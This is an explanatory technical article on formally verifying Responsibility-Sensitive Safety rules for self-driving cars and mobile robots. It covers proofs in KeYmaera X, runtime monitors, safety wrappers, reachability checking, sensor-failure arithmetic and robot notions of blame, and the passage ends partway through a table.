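### Separating the proof from the assumption

Real road users don't all comply, so it helps to keep the mathematics apart from the claim about behaviour. Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, state the split that Hasuo's research group uses:

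- The **conditional safety lemma** says that there is no collision if all vehicles comply with the rules.
- The **rule compliance assumption** says that all vehicles do comply.

Only the lemma needs a mathematical proof. Each rule pairs a condition, such as a safe gap, with a proper response, such as braking at 4 m/s². Proving the lemma means showing that a car will not collide if it starts the response while the condition holds. The proof is feasible because it doesn't have to describe the car's engine or neural networks.

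Hasuo extends this to a whole drive with several rules. The car never collides if, at every moment, either the condition of at least one rule holds or the car is carrying out a response that it began while the matching condition held. The theorem is easy to prove, but applying it requires a list of rules that covers every situation the car meets, and each rule needs its own proof.

An incomplete list can be dangerous. Haydon and colleagues cite a study in which the autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator, drove dangerously at a junction even though an RSS software library was supervising it. They explain that the library was essentially applying the rule for following a car in a single lane.

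They consider the compliance assumption realistic, because standards can require vehicles to follow the rules and pedestrians need only obey mild ones, such as not jumping onto a highway. Today's human drivers do not fully comply, as the safe-distance violations in the German highway recordings showed. But many of those violations would not matter to a self-driving car behind these drivers, since its guarantee requires only that they stay within the limits on braking and reversing. It is therefore better to state the assumption separately for each rule than to assume that everybody follows all of them.

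### A proof rule on a small example

Machine-checked proofs about vehicles often use a rule for loops. Suppose a controller repeats the same cycle indefinitely, and the aim is to prove that some property *P* always holds at the end of a cycle. It is enough to find an invariant *J* for which three things are true:

1. *J* holds at the start.
2. Whenever *J* holds, so does *P*.
3. If *J* holds before a cycle, it holds after it.

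Suppose a car at position *x*, moving at speed *v*, must not cross a stop line at position *s*. In each cycle of up to 0.3 seconds, the car either brakes at *b* = 4 m/s² or accelerates at *a* = 2 m/s². The property *P* is *x* ≤ *s*.

Using *P* itself as the invariant does not work. A car 1 m before the line at 10 m/s satisfies *P*, but will cross the line during the next cycle whatever it does. This is the butterfly effect in miniature. The invariant has to include the distance the car needs to stop:

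*x* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *s*

The left-hand side is the point where the car would stop if it braked now. If the car starts at rest before the line, the invariant holds initially. The invariant also implies *P*, because *v*²/(2*b*) is never negative. That leaves the third requirement, which has two cases.

If the car brakes for *t* seconds, it moves forward by *vt* − ½*bt*² and its speed falls to *v* − *bt*. Its new stopping point is

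*x* + *vt* − ½*bt*² + (*v* − *bt*)²/(2*b*) = *x* + *v*²/(2*b*)

so braking leaves the stopping point where it was, and the invariant still holds.

Accelerating moves the stopping point forward, so the controller may do so only if there would still be room to stop after a full cycle. With a cycle length of *T*, the test is

*x* + *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) ≤ *s*

At 10 m/s this requires about 17.1 m, of which the car uses 3.1 m during the cycle and 14.0 m to stop afterwards. If the cycle ends early, the stopping point has moved less, so the invariant still holds. Together the two cases prove that the car never crosses the line, however many cycles it runs.

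*Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) uses the same invariant in a harder setting, where a Java program that works with rounded numbers controls a car that moves continuously.

### The proof in KeYmaera X

Strauss and Mitsch applied the loop rule to RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous movement. In each cycle of their model, the cars may have any acceleration within their limits if the gap is safe. If the gap is unsafe, the follower must brake at *b* or harder. The cars then move until the next check, and the response time *ρ* is the longest delay allowed between checks. Because the model does not fix the acceleration, the proof covers every controller that stays within these limits.

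The invariant compares two stopping points. If *x*₁ and *v* are the follower's position and speed, and *x*₂ and *u* are the leader's, it requires the follower to be behind the leader and

*x*₁ + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *x*₂ + *u*²/(2*B*)

For two cars at 30 m/s, with the earlier example values, the invariant requires a gap of 56.25 m, while the safe distance is 69.9 m. The difference of about 13.6 m is the most that the follower's margin over the invariant's required gap can shrink during one response time.

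The third requirement of the loop rule again produces two cases. KeYmaera X could prove the braking case automatically, but the arithmetic for free driving was too complicated. A computer can in principle decide any statement of this kind about real numbers, but here it would not have finished in a reasonable time. Strauss and Mitsch therefore added intermediate steps, or "cuts". One is that a gap long enough for the full response time is also long enough for any shorter time. Others are that the follower's acceleration is never more dangerous than the maximum, and the leader's braking is never more dangerous than *B*.

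They proved the rule for oncoming cars in the same way, but with one minimum braking rate for both cars. The 2017 definition allows the car in the wrong lane a different rate. They left sideways movement for future work. A car normally has to stop before it can reverse, so the model can treat forward and backward driving separately. But a car drifting left can start drifting right without pausing, and the lengthwise invariants do not carry over easily.

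The model also ignores tyre friction. With friction, the equations of motion would no longer have exact solutions, and the proof would need more advanced methods.

The printed version of the paper contains two errors, so it matters which text the software checked. First, its invariant uses the follower's speed on both sides of the inequality. Suppose a follower at 10 m/s is 7 m behind a stationary car. The printed inequality holds, because 12.5 is less than 7 + 6.25, but the follower needs 12.5 m to stop and will crash. Second, the printed rule for an unsafe gap lacks a minus sign, so it would force a moving leader to accelerate hard instead of limiting its braking.

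These are probably typos, since the surrounding text describes the correct versions, but a reader would have to check the model file to be sure. Hasuo calls proved RSS rules "irrevocable". A correct theorem does stay correct, but that is little help to an engineer who copies a different formula from the page.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves a related result for two cars in a single lane. The result applies whether the controlled car is behind or ahead of the other, and requires a fixed minimum distance between them. The proof excludes starting positions from which no controller could avoid a crash.

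### Turning across oncoming traffic

Junctions are harder because the cars can arrive in any order and react to each other. Haydon and colleagues studied a car turning right across an oncoming lane where traffic drives on the left. Both drivers have a green light, and no other vehicle matters. In the proper response they examined, the turning car brakes as hard as it can, and they looked for the conditions under which this is safe.

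The researchers described each car with three small diagrams, for its position, speed and reaction timer. Software combined the six diagrams into one that contains every possible order of events. It marked as unsafe every state with both cars in the area where their paths cross, then worked backwards to the start, calculating at each step what must be true to avoid those states. The result was a condition on the two cars' initial positions and speeds. The calculation took a couple of minutes, and the researchers had to supply a few simple facts, such as that the turning car's speed is never negative.

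If the turning car brakes fully, it may stop in the oncoming lane, so the proof partly relies on the other driver to brake. In the model, that driver starts to react when the turning car enters the crossing area. With the study's values, the driver accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, then brakes at 5 m/s². A driver initially travelling at 15 m/s therefore needs about 29 m to stop. If the turning car is going to stop in the way, the other car must be at least that far from the crossing area when the turning car enters it.

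The researchers then simulated 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each with eight different accelerations for the oncoming car:

| | Condition holds | Condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| At least one simulation ended in a collision | 0 | 558 |
| No simulation ended in a collision | 2,296 | 62 |

The theorem predicts the zero, and because the simulated drivers obeyed the same rules as those in the proof, the result is little evidence about real drivers. The 62 apparent false alarms are more informative. They are only 10% of the starting points the condition rejected, so the condition is not much stricter than necessary. Some may not be false alarms, since an oncoming driver who behaved differently from the eight simulated ones might have crashed.

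The condition applies only to full braking. A turning car that fails it might still be safe if it accelerated out of the way, but that response would need its own condition and proof.

### Proving that the car gets there

A car that obeys RSS can avoid collisions and still fail to reach its destination. This matters most when a self-driving car has a fault and must stop on the hard shoulder. If the car is two lanes away from the shoulder, with traffic in between, it could keep braking to maintain safe gaps until it has missed the stopping place.

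*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022) extends the rules so that they guarantee arrival as well as safety. Hasuo and his colleagues write each claim as a *Hoare quadruple*, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

{*A*} *α* {*G*} : *S*

A quadruple of *A*, *α*, *G* and *S* means that if *A* is true at the start, the manoeuvre *α* will finish, the goal *G* will be true at the end, and the safety condition *S* will be true throughout. Ordinary RSS needs only the guarantee about *S*. If one manoeuvre ends in a state that the next one requires, their quadruples can be chained into a proof for the combined manoeuvre.

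The method plans a stop on the shoulder by working backwards from the stopping place. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and each lane change takes three seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 12.5 m, so the car must be on the shoulder at least that far before the stopping place. It covers 30 m during a lane change, so it must start leaving the middle lane at least 42.5 m before the stopping place, and the lane beyond that at least 72.5 m before it. At each stage, the method also adds the gaps the car needs to other vehicles.

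The plan can also branch. If another car is alongside, the machine might accelerate and merge ahead of it, or brake and merge behind it. Each option has its own starting condition, and the machine can guarantee a safe stop if at least one of these conditions holds.

*Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Hasuo, 2023) gives two simulated examples. In the first, a planner without safety rules cut in dangerously. With ordinary RSS it drove safely but never reached the shoulder. With the goal-aware rules it braked, merged behind the other car and stopped where it should. In the second example, all three versions reached the goal, but the goal-aware one was faster because a stronger proof established that it could safely accelerate and merge ahead. The stronger proof therefore allowed less cautious driving, but two selected examples cannot establish how often it would do so in ordinary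 traffic.

The guarantee of arrival also depends on the other vehicles keeping a constant speed, which the rule for pulling over assumes (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023, *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*). Real drivers often slow down to let somebody in, or speed up to prevent it.

Eberhart and his co-authors therefore add a fallback. If another vehicle changes speed, the car switches to ordinary RSS, which still protects it from collisions but no longer guarantees that it will reach the shoulder. They extend the quadruple to separate assumptions from guarantees, and prove a stronger result for when other vehicles' speeds stay constant than for when they change. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) models the same pull-over scenario in Event-B, a method for building a system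 in stages, from a simple model to a detailed one.

### What nobody has proved yet

No published proof seems to cover the whole of RSS, and the machine-checked or automated proofs cover only a few situations:

| Part of RSS | Written proof | Machine-checked or automated proof |
|---|---|---|
| One car following another | Yes | Strauss and Mitsch |
| Two oncoming cars in one lane | Outline only | Strauss and Mitsch, with equal minimum braking |
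| Parallel lanes with sideways gaps | Yes | None known for the general rule |
| Junctions | Brief remark | Haydon and colleagues, for two cars and one response |
| Hidden road users | Flawed where a building or fence blocks the view | None known |
| Pedestrians and open spaces such as car parks | No separate proof | None known |

The sideways rules are probably the most important gap, because nearly every other part of the model depends on them. They are also awkward to formalise, since RSS filters out small wobbles based on where a car will go next, and an invariant normally refers only to the present.

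Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved the tools more than it has filled these gaps. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) makes it easier to reuse a proof after changing the model. For ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, transferring a safety proof from one description of the safe region to another had taken more than 200 manual proof commands, and the new method needs 16. The same approach could also help with RSS, since its rules for different roads have much in common.

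*ScenicProver* (2025) combines proofs with tests. In its automatic emergency braking example, the researchers used the theorem prover Lean 4 to prove that a filter on the car's throttle is safe. A separate proof combines the guarantees for the sensing, the controller and the actuator into the claim that the whole car keeps its distance. That proof involves rounding numbers up and down, and no algorithm can settle all statements of that kind. Manufacturers guarantee the distance sensors only in certain conditions. Outside those conditions, the researchers tested the sensing in simulation, with a target confidence of 99.9%, so the claim about the whole car rests partly on a statistical estimate.

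## From a proved rule to a working machine

The proof for one car following another assumes that the follower measures the gap exactly and brakes at *b* or harder as soon as its response time ends. A real car estimates the gap from cameras and radar, runs a program that may contain errors, and has brakes that take a moment to build up force. Engineers can rely on the theorem for a real car only if they can show that its program, sensors and brakes all match the model.

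### Turning a model into a program

A computer could not run the model that Strauss and Mitsch proved safe. While the gap is safe, the model allows any acceleration within the limits, but a program has to pick one value. The program also needs a rule for what to do when the gap exactly equals the safe distance, a length for each control cycle, and a number of cycles to run.

Programmers can make these choices without losing the proof if they use *refinement*. Program A refines program B if B can also reach every state that A can reach, so if B never reaches a collision, A doesn't either. For example, if the model allows a follower to accelerate at up to 2 m/s² while the gap is safe, a follower that always accelerates at 2 m/s² when the gap is safe refines the model. An attempt to prove refinement for a follower that accelerates at 3 m/s² would fail.

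Strauss and Mitsch proved a refinement in which the follower always accelerates, and the leader always brakes, as hard as the model allows. This is a good test because the safe-distance formula is based on this worst case, though nobody should drive this way.

They then translated such programs into Python through an intermediate language that has only assignments, if-else choices and while loops, each with a direct equivalent in Python. They proved that the Python program can reach only states that the original program can reach, so the safety proof covers the Python program too. Testers can also find mistakes in the formal model by running the code before anyone has a safety proof, because if the Python program crashes a simulated car, the model must allow the same crash.

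This proof assumes that Python calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. The rounding error in a safe distance of 70 m is usually far smaller than an atom, but it could make a comparison come out wrong. Strauss and Mitsch suggest *interval arithmetic*, in which the computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number. The car would then brake if the lower bound on the gap fell below the upper bound on the safe distance. Engineers can treat measurement errors the same way. If a sensor gives a gap of 72 m and could be wrong by 3 m, the car should act as if the gap were 69 m.

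The Python code runs only in simulation. VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues published in 2018, goes further by turning a proved model into machine code and including the rounding in the proof.

### Monitors derived from the model

Car makers are unlikely to rewrite a whole planner in such a restricted language. ModelPlex, a method Strauss and Mitsch also use, derives a runtime monitor from the proved model, so the existing planner can stay. The monitor checks whether the model could have moved from the state before each step to the state after it. If the drive begins in a permitted state and every step passes, the safety proof applies to the whole drive.

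The theorem prover does the difficult work in advance. It reduces the model to a formula that contains only arithmetic and comparisons, so the car just has to insert its measurements. For a car following another, the formula accepts a decision in either of two cases:

- The gap is safe, and both accelerations are within their limits.
- The gap is unsafe, and the follower brakes at *b* or harder or is already stationary, while the leader stays within its braking limit.

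Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 69 m apart, and the planner selects a constant speed. With the earlier example values, the safe distance is 69.9 m, so neither case applies and the monitor raises an alarm.

Strauss and Mitsch tested this with a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one cycle too long. The monitor raised the alarm at that moment, when braking would still have prevented a collision, but the controller carried on and hit the leader. When a simulation ends in a crash without an earlier alarm, the mistake is in the model.

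A monitor can check both the planner and the physics against the model. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² and the model allows only 8, no step of the model matches what happened, so the proof no longer applies. The monitor may detect a mismatch too late to help, for example if the car is already on ice.

Because the monitor is derived from the model, mistakes in the model carry over to it. The monitor printed in the paper has the same missing minus sign as the printed rule for an unsafe gap. Taken literally, it would raise an alarm whenever the gap was too short and a moving leader did anything except accelerate hard.

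Engineers can also use RSS without any of these proofs. *Towards Standardization of AV Safety*, which Mobileye lists among the papers supporting the model, presents an open-source C++ library. The library takes a list of nearby road users, checks whether the situation with each one is dangerous, and combines the responses into limits on the car's acceleration. It covers sideways gaps and junctions, where machine-checked proofs are scarce. No proof shows that its code matches the RSS definitions, so users have to rely on tests and on reading the code.

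Proving the code correct would not remove every risk either. The RSS library in the junction simulation that Haydon and colleagues discuss may have applied the single-lane rule correctly, but that rule was wrong for a junction. Code that correctly implements the printed safe-distance formula also depends on the formula's hidden condition on braking.

### A simple checker beside a complex planner

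A modern planner may contain a neural network with millions of parameters, which is probably too complex to model formally. The experts whose views Troubitsyna and colleagues summarized thought formal methods could instead treat the network as a black box and describe the monitors and "safety wrappers" around it.

The best-known wrapper is the *simplex architecture*, which control engineers developed in the 1990s. It combines an advanced controller that does the ordinary driving, a simple baseline controller that keeps the car safe, and a decision module that switches between them. RSS fits this design well. The advanced controller can be any planner, the baseline controller carries out the proper response, and the decision module switches to it just before the safe-distance condition fails.

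Eberhart and colleagues proved in 2023 that this arrangement is safe even if nothing is known about the advanced controller. The proof requires that the baseline controller is correct and that the decision module always switches to it while it can still keep the machine safe. For their example of pulling over on a motorway, they also assume that the planner cannot jump across a lane without passing through the space in between.

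Switching back is harder to get right. If the decision module used the same threshold in both directions, the car could switch between the controllers many times a second. Eberhart and colleagues therefore use two margins. For example, the module might switch to the baseline controller when the gap shrinks to 1 m above the safe distance, and switch back only when it grows to 3 m above.

Even with two margins, the car could in principle keep switching between controllers forever and never finish its manoeuvre. One remedy is a counter that leaves the baseline controller in charge after a fixed number of switches. The other is a timer that keeps the baseline controller on for a minimum period each time and stops handing back control after a deadline.

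They also stack the wrappers, so that the goal-aware rules for reaching the hard shoulder take over from the planner when necessary, and ordinary RSS takes over from those rules. The guarantees match those of the fallback described earlier. If other vehicles change speed, the proof also assumes that none of them hits the car from behind. The printed proof does not show that the program for the full stack ends, so that program would also need the counter or the timer.

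The simulations used a research prototype planner from the car maker Mazda. It generates many short paths and picks the one that scores best. There were no collisions, and the automated car reached the shoulder whenever the other vehicles did not brake. In one run, another car braked for two seconds just as the automated car was accelerating to merge ahead of a third car. Ordinary RSS took over and applied the brakes. When the danger had passed, the goal-aware rules took control again, and the automated car merged behind the third car instead and still stopped at the right place.

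Eberhart and colleagues' claim that controllers backed by logical proofs "never go wrong" is too strong for a real car, because the decision module has to know where the other vehicles are. If it relies on the same sensors as the planner, it will also fail to detect a lorry that the planner misses.

### Checking everywhere the others could go

The RSS rules have to cover each kind of road in advance. Another kind of checker works during the drive. It calculates every place that other road users could reach in the next few seconds, called their *reachable set*, and the car may use only paths that stay out of it.

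Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s². After one second it will have travelled 6 to 11 m, and after two seconds 6.25 to 24 m, where 6.25 m is its stopping distance under full braking. If the crossing is 30 m away, the car needs at least 2.4 seconds to reach it. A machine that will be clear of the crossing by then may go ahead.

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated this approach in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a safety layer for city traffic. The layer is meant to ensure "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within traffic law. Like RSS, it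 gives no guarantee against drivers who break the rules.

The main obstacle used to be computing time. According to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an article from the Technical University of Munich, the researchers solved this with simplified models of the other road users. A simplified car can move more freely than a real one, so its reachable set is larger than the true set and always contains it. This larger set is also quick to calculate. The software calculates three to six seconds ahead.

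A path that is safe for six seconds could still lead to an unavoidable crash in the seventh. The car therefore follows a new path only if it has found an emergency manoeuvre that starts from that path and ends in a state in which it can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still at a suitable place. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains by induction why this works. The car starts with a verified emergency manoeuvre. At each planning step, it either finds a new path with its own emergency manoeuvre or carries out the manoeuvre it already has.

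The emergency manoeuvre also affects usefulness. A car travelling at 15 m/s stops in 3.75 seconds if it brakes at 4 m/s², and in half that time at 8 m/s². With gentle braking, the checker has to look further ahead, so the reachable sets grow and it rejects more paths. Hard braking lets it permit more paths, but jolts the passengers more whenever the car brakes in an emergency. *Tackling Occlusions* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

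Pek and colleagues tested their checker on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even when its planner did not take other road users into account. This is good evidence that the checker kept the car safe, but it does not show that a car with such a planner would be comfortable to ride in. TUM reports that the checker did not reduce driving performance in simulations based on data from test drives in Munich.

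Pek and Althoff (2021) also ran the method in real time in a BMW 7-series. The group evaluated it in more than a hundred tests with this car and in simulations based on real traffic. A hundred successful tests are useful evidence that the software works in a real vehicle, but they can't confirm the guarantee, which concerns situations that may occur once in millions of hours.

Newer work uses such checkers to supervise planners that would be hard to verify directly:

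- **Language models.** In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes driving decisions. The checker uses the full range of possible movements to rule out collisions, but only the most likely paths of other vehicles to rule out breaches of traffic law. The guarantee against collisions is therefore stronger than the one against breaking the law.
- **Planners that refine random paths.** *DualShield* (2026) works backwards from a collision to find every state in which the car could no longer avoid one if the other driver always made the worst possible move. This calculation is slow, so the researchers do it in advance and the car looks up the answer.
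- **Planners with many parts.** *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each part of the planner to supply an emergency path along with the path it prefers. If a check fails, the car can fall back on another layer.

### Do the sensors fail independently?

All these checkers depend on sensing. RSS distinguishes two serious sensing errors. In a *miss*, the car mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one. In a *ghost*, it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, and may brake hard with another car behind it.

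The 2017 paper sets a target of less than one such error per billion hours. Testing this directly would require more than a billion hours of data, which is what 3.3 million American drivers produce in a year. The paper instead proposes building three separate sensing systems and combining their outputs by majority vote. The result is wrong only if at least two systems make the same kind of error at the same time.

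Suppose each system has a probability *p* of a miss in any hour, and the same probability of a ghost. If two systems were independent, both would miss in the same hour with probability *p*². The paper allows for some dependence by using *cp*² instead. There are three pairs of systems and two kinds of error, so the total probability of a wrong vote is at most 6*cp*². If *p* is one in 100,000 and *c* is 1, the total is 0.6 in a billion. Engineers would need about 100,000 hours of data for each system, or roughly three times that for the usual 95% confidence.

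Everything depends on *c*. The table gives the error rate that each system must achieve to meet the target of one in a billion:

| *c* | Each system may make each kind of error once in |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 77,000 hours |
| 10 | 245,000 hours |
| 100 | 775,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.4 million hours |

The requirement grows only with the square root of *c*, so the argument still holds with a fair amount of dependence, if engineers know how much there is. They can't learn that from 100,000 hours of data, because simultaneous errors should hardly ever appear in it. The method was meant to avoid testing directly whether such errors are rare enough, which would take about three billion hours.

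The argument that the sensors' errors are independent therefore depends on how the sensors work. Bad weather impairs cameras but not radar, while metal objects can interfere with radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The 2017 paper argues that they would still make different errors, because the camera would miss objects while the lidar would detect nonexistent ones in the reflections from droplets.

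This is plausible for typical errors, but bad conditions can make two sensors fail together even when neither affects the other. Suppose thick fog occurs in 1% of hours, and two systems make errors only then, each with a probability of one in 1,000 per foggy hour. Each system averages one error in 100,000 hours, as required. But both fail together in one hour in 100 million, so *c* is 100. If all three systems behave like this, the bound on wrong votes is 60 times the target. The inventors reply that a car in heavy fog would detect danger everywhere and slow down. That helps if the sensors detect objects that aren't there, but not if they miss real ones.

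Weast proposes two channels instead of three, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and they are independent, both fail together about once in 100 million hours. But with only two channels, there is no majority to settle a disagreement. A car that brakes when either channel detects danger misses very few real dangers but has twice as many false detections as it would with one channel. If it brakes only when both agree, it has very few false detections but misses twice as many real dangers.

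Weast considers ghosts mainly a comfort problem, provided that other drivers keep a safe distance. But more than a third of the vehicles in the German highway recordings followed too closely to meet that condition. If each channel produced a ghost once in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would brake unnecessarily about twice a day.

Weast also overstates how hard it would be to test the car as a whole. Ten million hours at 30 miles per hour is 300 million miles, not 30 billion. Waymo's driverless cars had driven nearly 300 million miles by mid-2026, although with many versions of the software.

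### Which sensing errors matter

A safety model can help engineers decide which errors to worry about. Missing a parked car 50 m from the road makes no difference to what RSS requires, so Weast would not count it as a failure. But a small error can matter a great deal if it is in the wrong direction. Suppose a car at 30 m/s detects a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead and misjudges its position by 5 m, an error of just over 3%. If the vehicle is blocking the lane but the car places it on the verge, the car won't begin the 3 m/s² of braking that it needs to stop in time. The inventors of RSS therefore want engineers to measure sideways errors relative to the lane.

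*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a score from 0 to 1. The metric uses predictions of where all road users will be for slightly longer than the car needs to stop. An undetected road user who would come within the RSS safe distance counts as critical, and the score drops according to how badly a collision would hurt someone.

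In one street scene, a detector found five of nine road users and made no false detections. Its precision was 100% by the usual measure, but its safety score was zero because it missed a cyclist in the car's path.

The score can also change which detector looks better. On a public set of driving recordings, the neural network Faster R-CNN was more accurate than the network YOLOv3 on a standard measure (0.64 against 0.51), but its safety score was slightly lower (0.46 against 0.48). Both networks are from 2018 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about the sensing in current cars.

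The verbal ratings are hard to defend. A score between 0.4 and 0.6 is rated "good", meaning a low probability of minor injuries, yet YOLOv3 received that rating while missing 40% of the objects. Volk and colleagues did not compare the ratings with real crashes. Calculating the score also requires the true position of every object, so engineers can use it to choose a detector but not to catch missed objects while the car is driving.

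### Delay

Sensing and computing also take time, which RSS includes in the response time. This delay grows if the car sends some of its computing to a server over a mobile network. For *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, researchers at Ulm University placed an imaginary object in front of a simulated car and measured how long it took to react. In 99% of runs, it reacted within 0.319 seconds with its own planner and within 0.450 seconds with a remote one.

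At 30 m/s, with the other values from the earlier example unchanged, the safe distance is 70.8 m with the car's own planner and 76.8 m with the remote one. Under a simple rule, the car would switch to its own planner as soon as the gap fell below 76.8 m. The Ulm researchers add an intermediate "guarded" state, in which the car keeps using the remote planner but wakes its own planner. This cuts the average time to switch from 96 to 54 milliseconds. Adding 54 milliseconds to the response time of the car's own planner gives a safe distance of 73.2 m, so the car can wait until the gap shrinks to that distance before switching.

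They tried this in eight drives on public roads in Ulm, with response times lengthened to make critical situations more common. Seven times the gap recovered while the car was in the guarded state, so the car did not have to switch. Six times the situation became dangerous after the car had prepared. Four times it became dangerous without passing through the guarded state, so the car had no chance to prepare.

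Using the 99% figure weakens the guarantee. A car that plans ten times a second would exceed this response time about once every ten seconds. The researchers consider this acceptable because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later and will probably be on time. But they note that dense traffic makes computing slower, so delays may cluster when gaps are short. They use an average switching time, which the car will often exceed.

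Their definition of response time also ends when the computer issues its command, whereas RSS assumes the car is already braking at *b* by then. If the braking force takes 0.6 seconds to build up, as it does for the first simulated driver in the UN regulation, a car at 30 m/s travels about 9 m further before it stops. Engineers have to add this to the safe distance by using a longer response time or a formula that models gradual braking.

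### What companies disclose

Strauss and Mitsch wrote in 2023 that Mobileye's research group had made RSS the basis of its self-driving car. Mobileye still promotes the model in 2026. Its RSS page explains the five rules and lists papers, editorials and standards, including a Chinese industry standard that uses RSS to define the minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and the proper response. But the page names no vehicle that runs RSS and gives no road results. Nvidia's programming guide for its Safety Force Field shows that developers can build that model into a car, which is weaker evidence of use than a list of cars that run it.

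Waymo publishes much more road data, but its crash rates reflect the whole vehicle and do not show whether its planner obeys a formal safety model. Most public evidence is therefore either a proof about a model or a crash count for cars whose planners are secret.

Companies could connect the two in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The experts at the 2024 seminar wanted developers to keep updating safety cases with data from the road, but found no standard format for them. They also considered it an open problem to describe the context on which a formal proof depends. For a car that uses RSS, that context includes the assumed limits on braking, the measured response time and the conditions in which the sensors work. A company could publish those values, along with how often its checker overruled the planner and how often other drivers exceeded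 the assumed limits.

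## Mobile robots among people

Few of the RSS rules apply to a robot that moves shelves around a warehouse or takes medicines down a hospital corridor. Apart from some provisions for open spaces such as car parks, RSS uses lanes to distinguish lengthwise gaps from sideways ones, and priority to determine who gives way. A person on foot can stop within a step or turn in any direction, and no traffic code determines who goes first through a doorway.

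In other ways the robot has an easier task than a car. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, stops in 56 cm if it brakes at 2 m/s². Stopping is also nearly always an acceptable fallback, because no vehicle is following the robot at motorway speed.

### Four kinds of safety, four ideas of blame

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves safety for a broad class of robot controllers. The proofs use KeYmaera, the predecessor of the theorem prover that Strauss and Mitsch later applied to RSS. The robots drive forwards along curves and repeatedly check whether they could still stop before hitting anything. The basic models assume nothing about how people move except that they have a top speed.

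No robot can prevent every collision, since somebody can always walk into it. The researchers therefore ask when the robot would be to blame, and they define four kinds of safety:

- **Static safety** means that the robot never hits anything stationary. The robot is to blame for every such collision, like a driver who hits a parked car.
- **Passive safety** means that the robot is at rest if a collision happens. Whoever was still moving is to blame.
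- **Passive friendly safety** means that the robot also leaves others enough room to stop. People are to blame only if they had that room and didn't use it.
- **Passive orientation safety** is for robots with a limited field of view. The robot is responsible for what it can see, and anyone who hits it from outside that field is to blame.

Under passive safety, a robot is not at fault for a collision if it was standing still at the time. This is reasonable for a robot that has been waiting by a wall, but not for one that has just darted in front of a jogger and stopped. Mitsch and colleagues say passive safety lets a robot "go kamikaze" in this way. The robotaxi in Koopman and Widen's example, which made an emergency stop in the path of a speeding car, would also satisfy passive safety, provided that it stopped before the impact.

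Passive friendly safety is closer to ordinary judgement, but it assumes that other people are paying attention. Someone who is blind or carrying a large box may have room to stop and still walk into the robot, and few people would blame them.

The orientation version resembles the common view that whoever hits from behind is at fault. It suits places with lanes, where others can easily tell which way the machine is facing and where it is going. In a hospital corridor, a visitor may not know that the robot can't see behind it.

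Passive safety does have the property that the inventors of RSS call utopia, because nobody would collide if everyone always stopped before contact.

### The distance for a robot and a walker

For passive safety, a robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance from every person is greater than

*v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(½*Aε*² + *ε*(*v* + *V*))

where *v* is the robot's speed, *V* is the person's top speed, *b* is the robot's braking, *A* is its maximum acceleration and *ε* is the longest delay before it can react, including sensing and computing. Otherwise it must brake, or stay where it is if it has already stopped.

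Suppose the robot and a walker approach each other at 1.5 m/s. The robot brakes at 2 m/s², can accelerate at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds.

| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *v*²/(2*b*) | The robot's braking distance from its present speed | 0.56 m |
| *Vv*/*b* | How far the person walks while the robot brakes | 1.13 m |
| The rest | Movement by both during the delay, and the extra braking needed if the robot speeds up in that time | 0.46 m |
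| Total | | 2.15 m |

In the worst case, the robot stops after 0.9 seconds, just as the walker reaches it. By then the robot has moved 0.80 m and the walker 1.35 m, so the walker's movement accounts for most of the gap. Unlike the movement of a leading car under RSS, a walker's movement can only lengthen the safe distance, because that distance has to allow for a walker heading straight for the robot.

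The required distance depends heavily on the top speed assumed for people. To allow for a jogger at 4 m/s, the same robot needs 4.40 m. If it allows only for walkers and a jogger comes straight at it from 2.15 m away, it may still be moving at 1 m/s when they collide.

The paper's table of distances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones, so readers will need to calculate from the formula instead. For a robot and an obstacle that both travel at 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the table gives 0.61 m, but the formula gives 1.70 m.

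### What the stricter notions cost

Static safety needs only the terms without *V*, which add up to 0.80 m in the example. Passive friendly safety adds the distance the person needs to stop:

*τV* + *V*²/(2*bₒ*)

where *τ* is the person's reaction time and *bₒ* is how quickly they can slow down. With the values used earlier for a pedestrian under RSS, 0.5 seconds and 2 m/s², this adds 1.31 m.

| Notion | Distance at which the robot may still accelerate |
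|---|---|
| Static | 0.80 m |
| Passive | 2.15 m |
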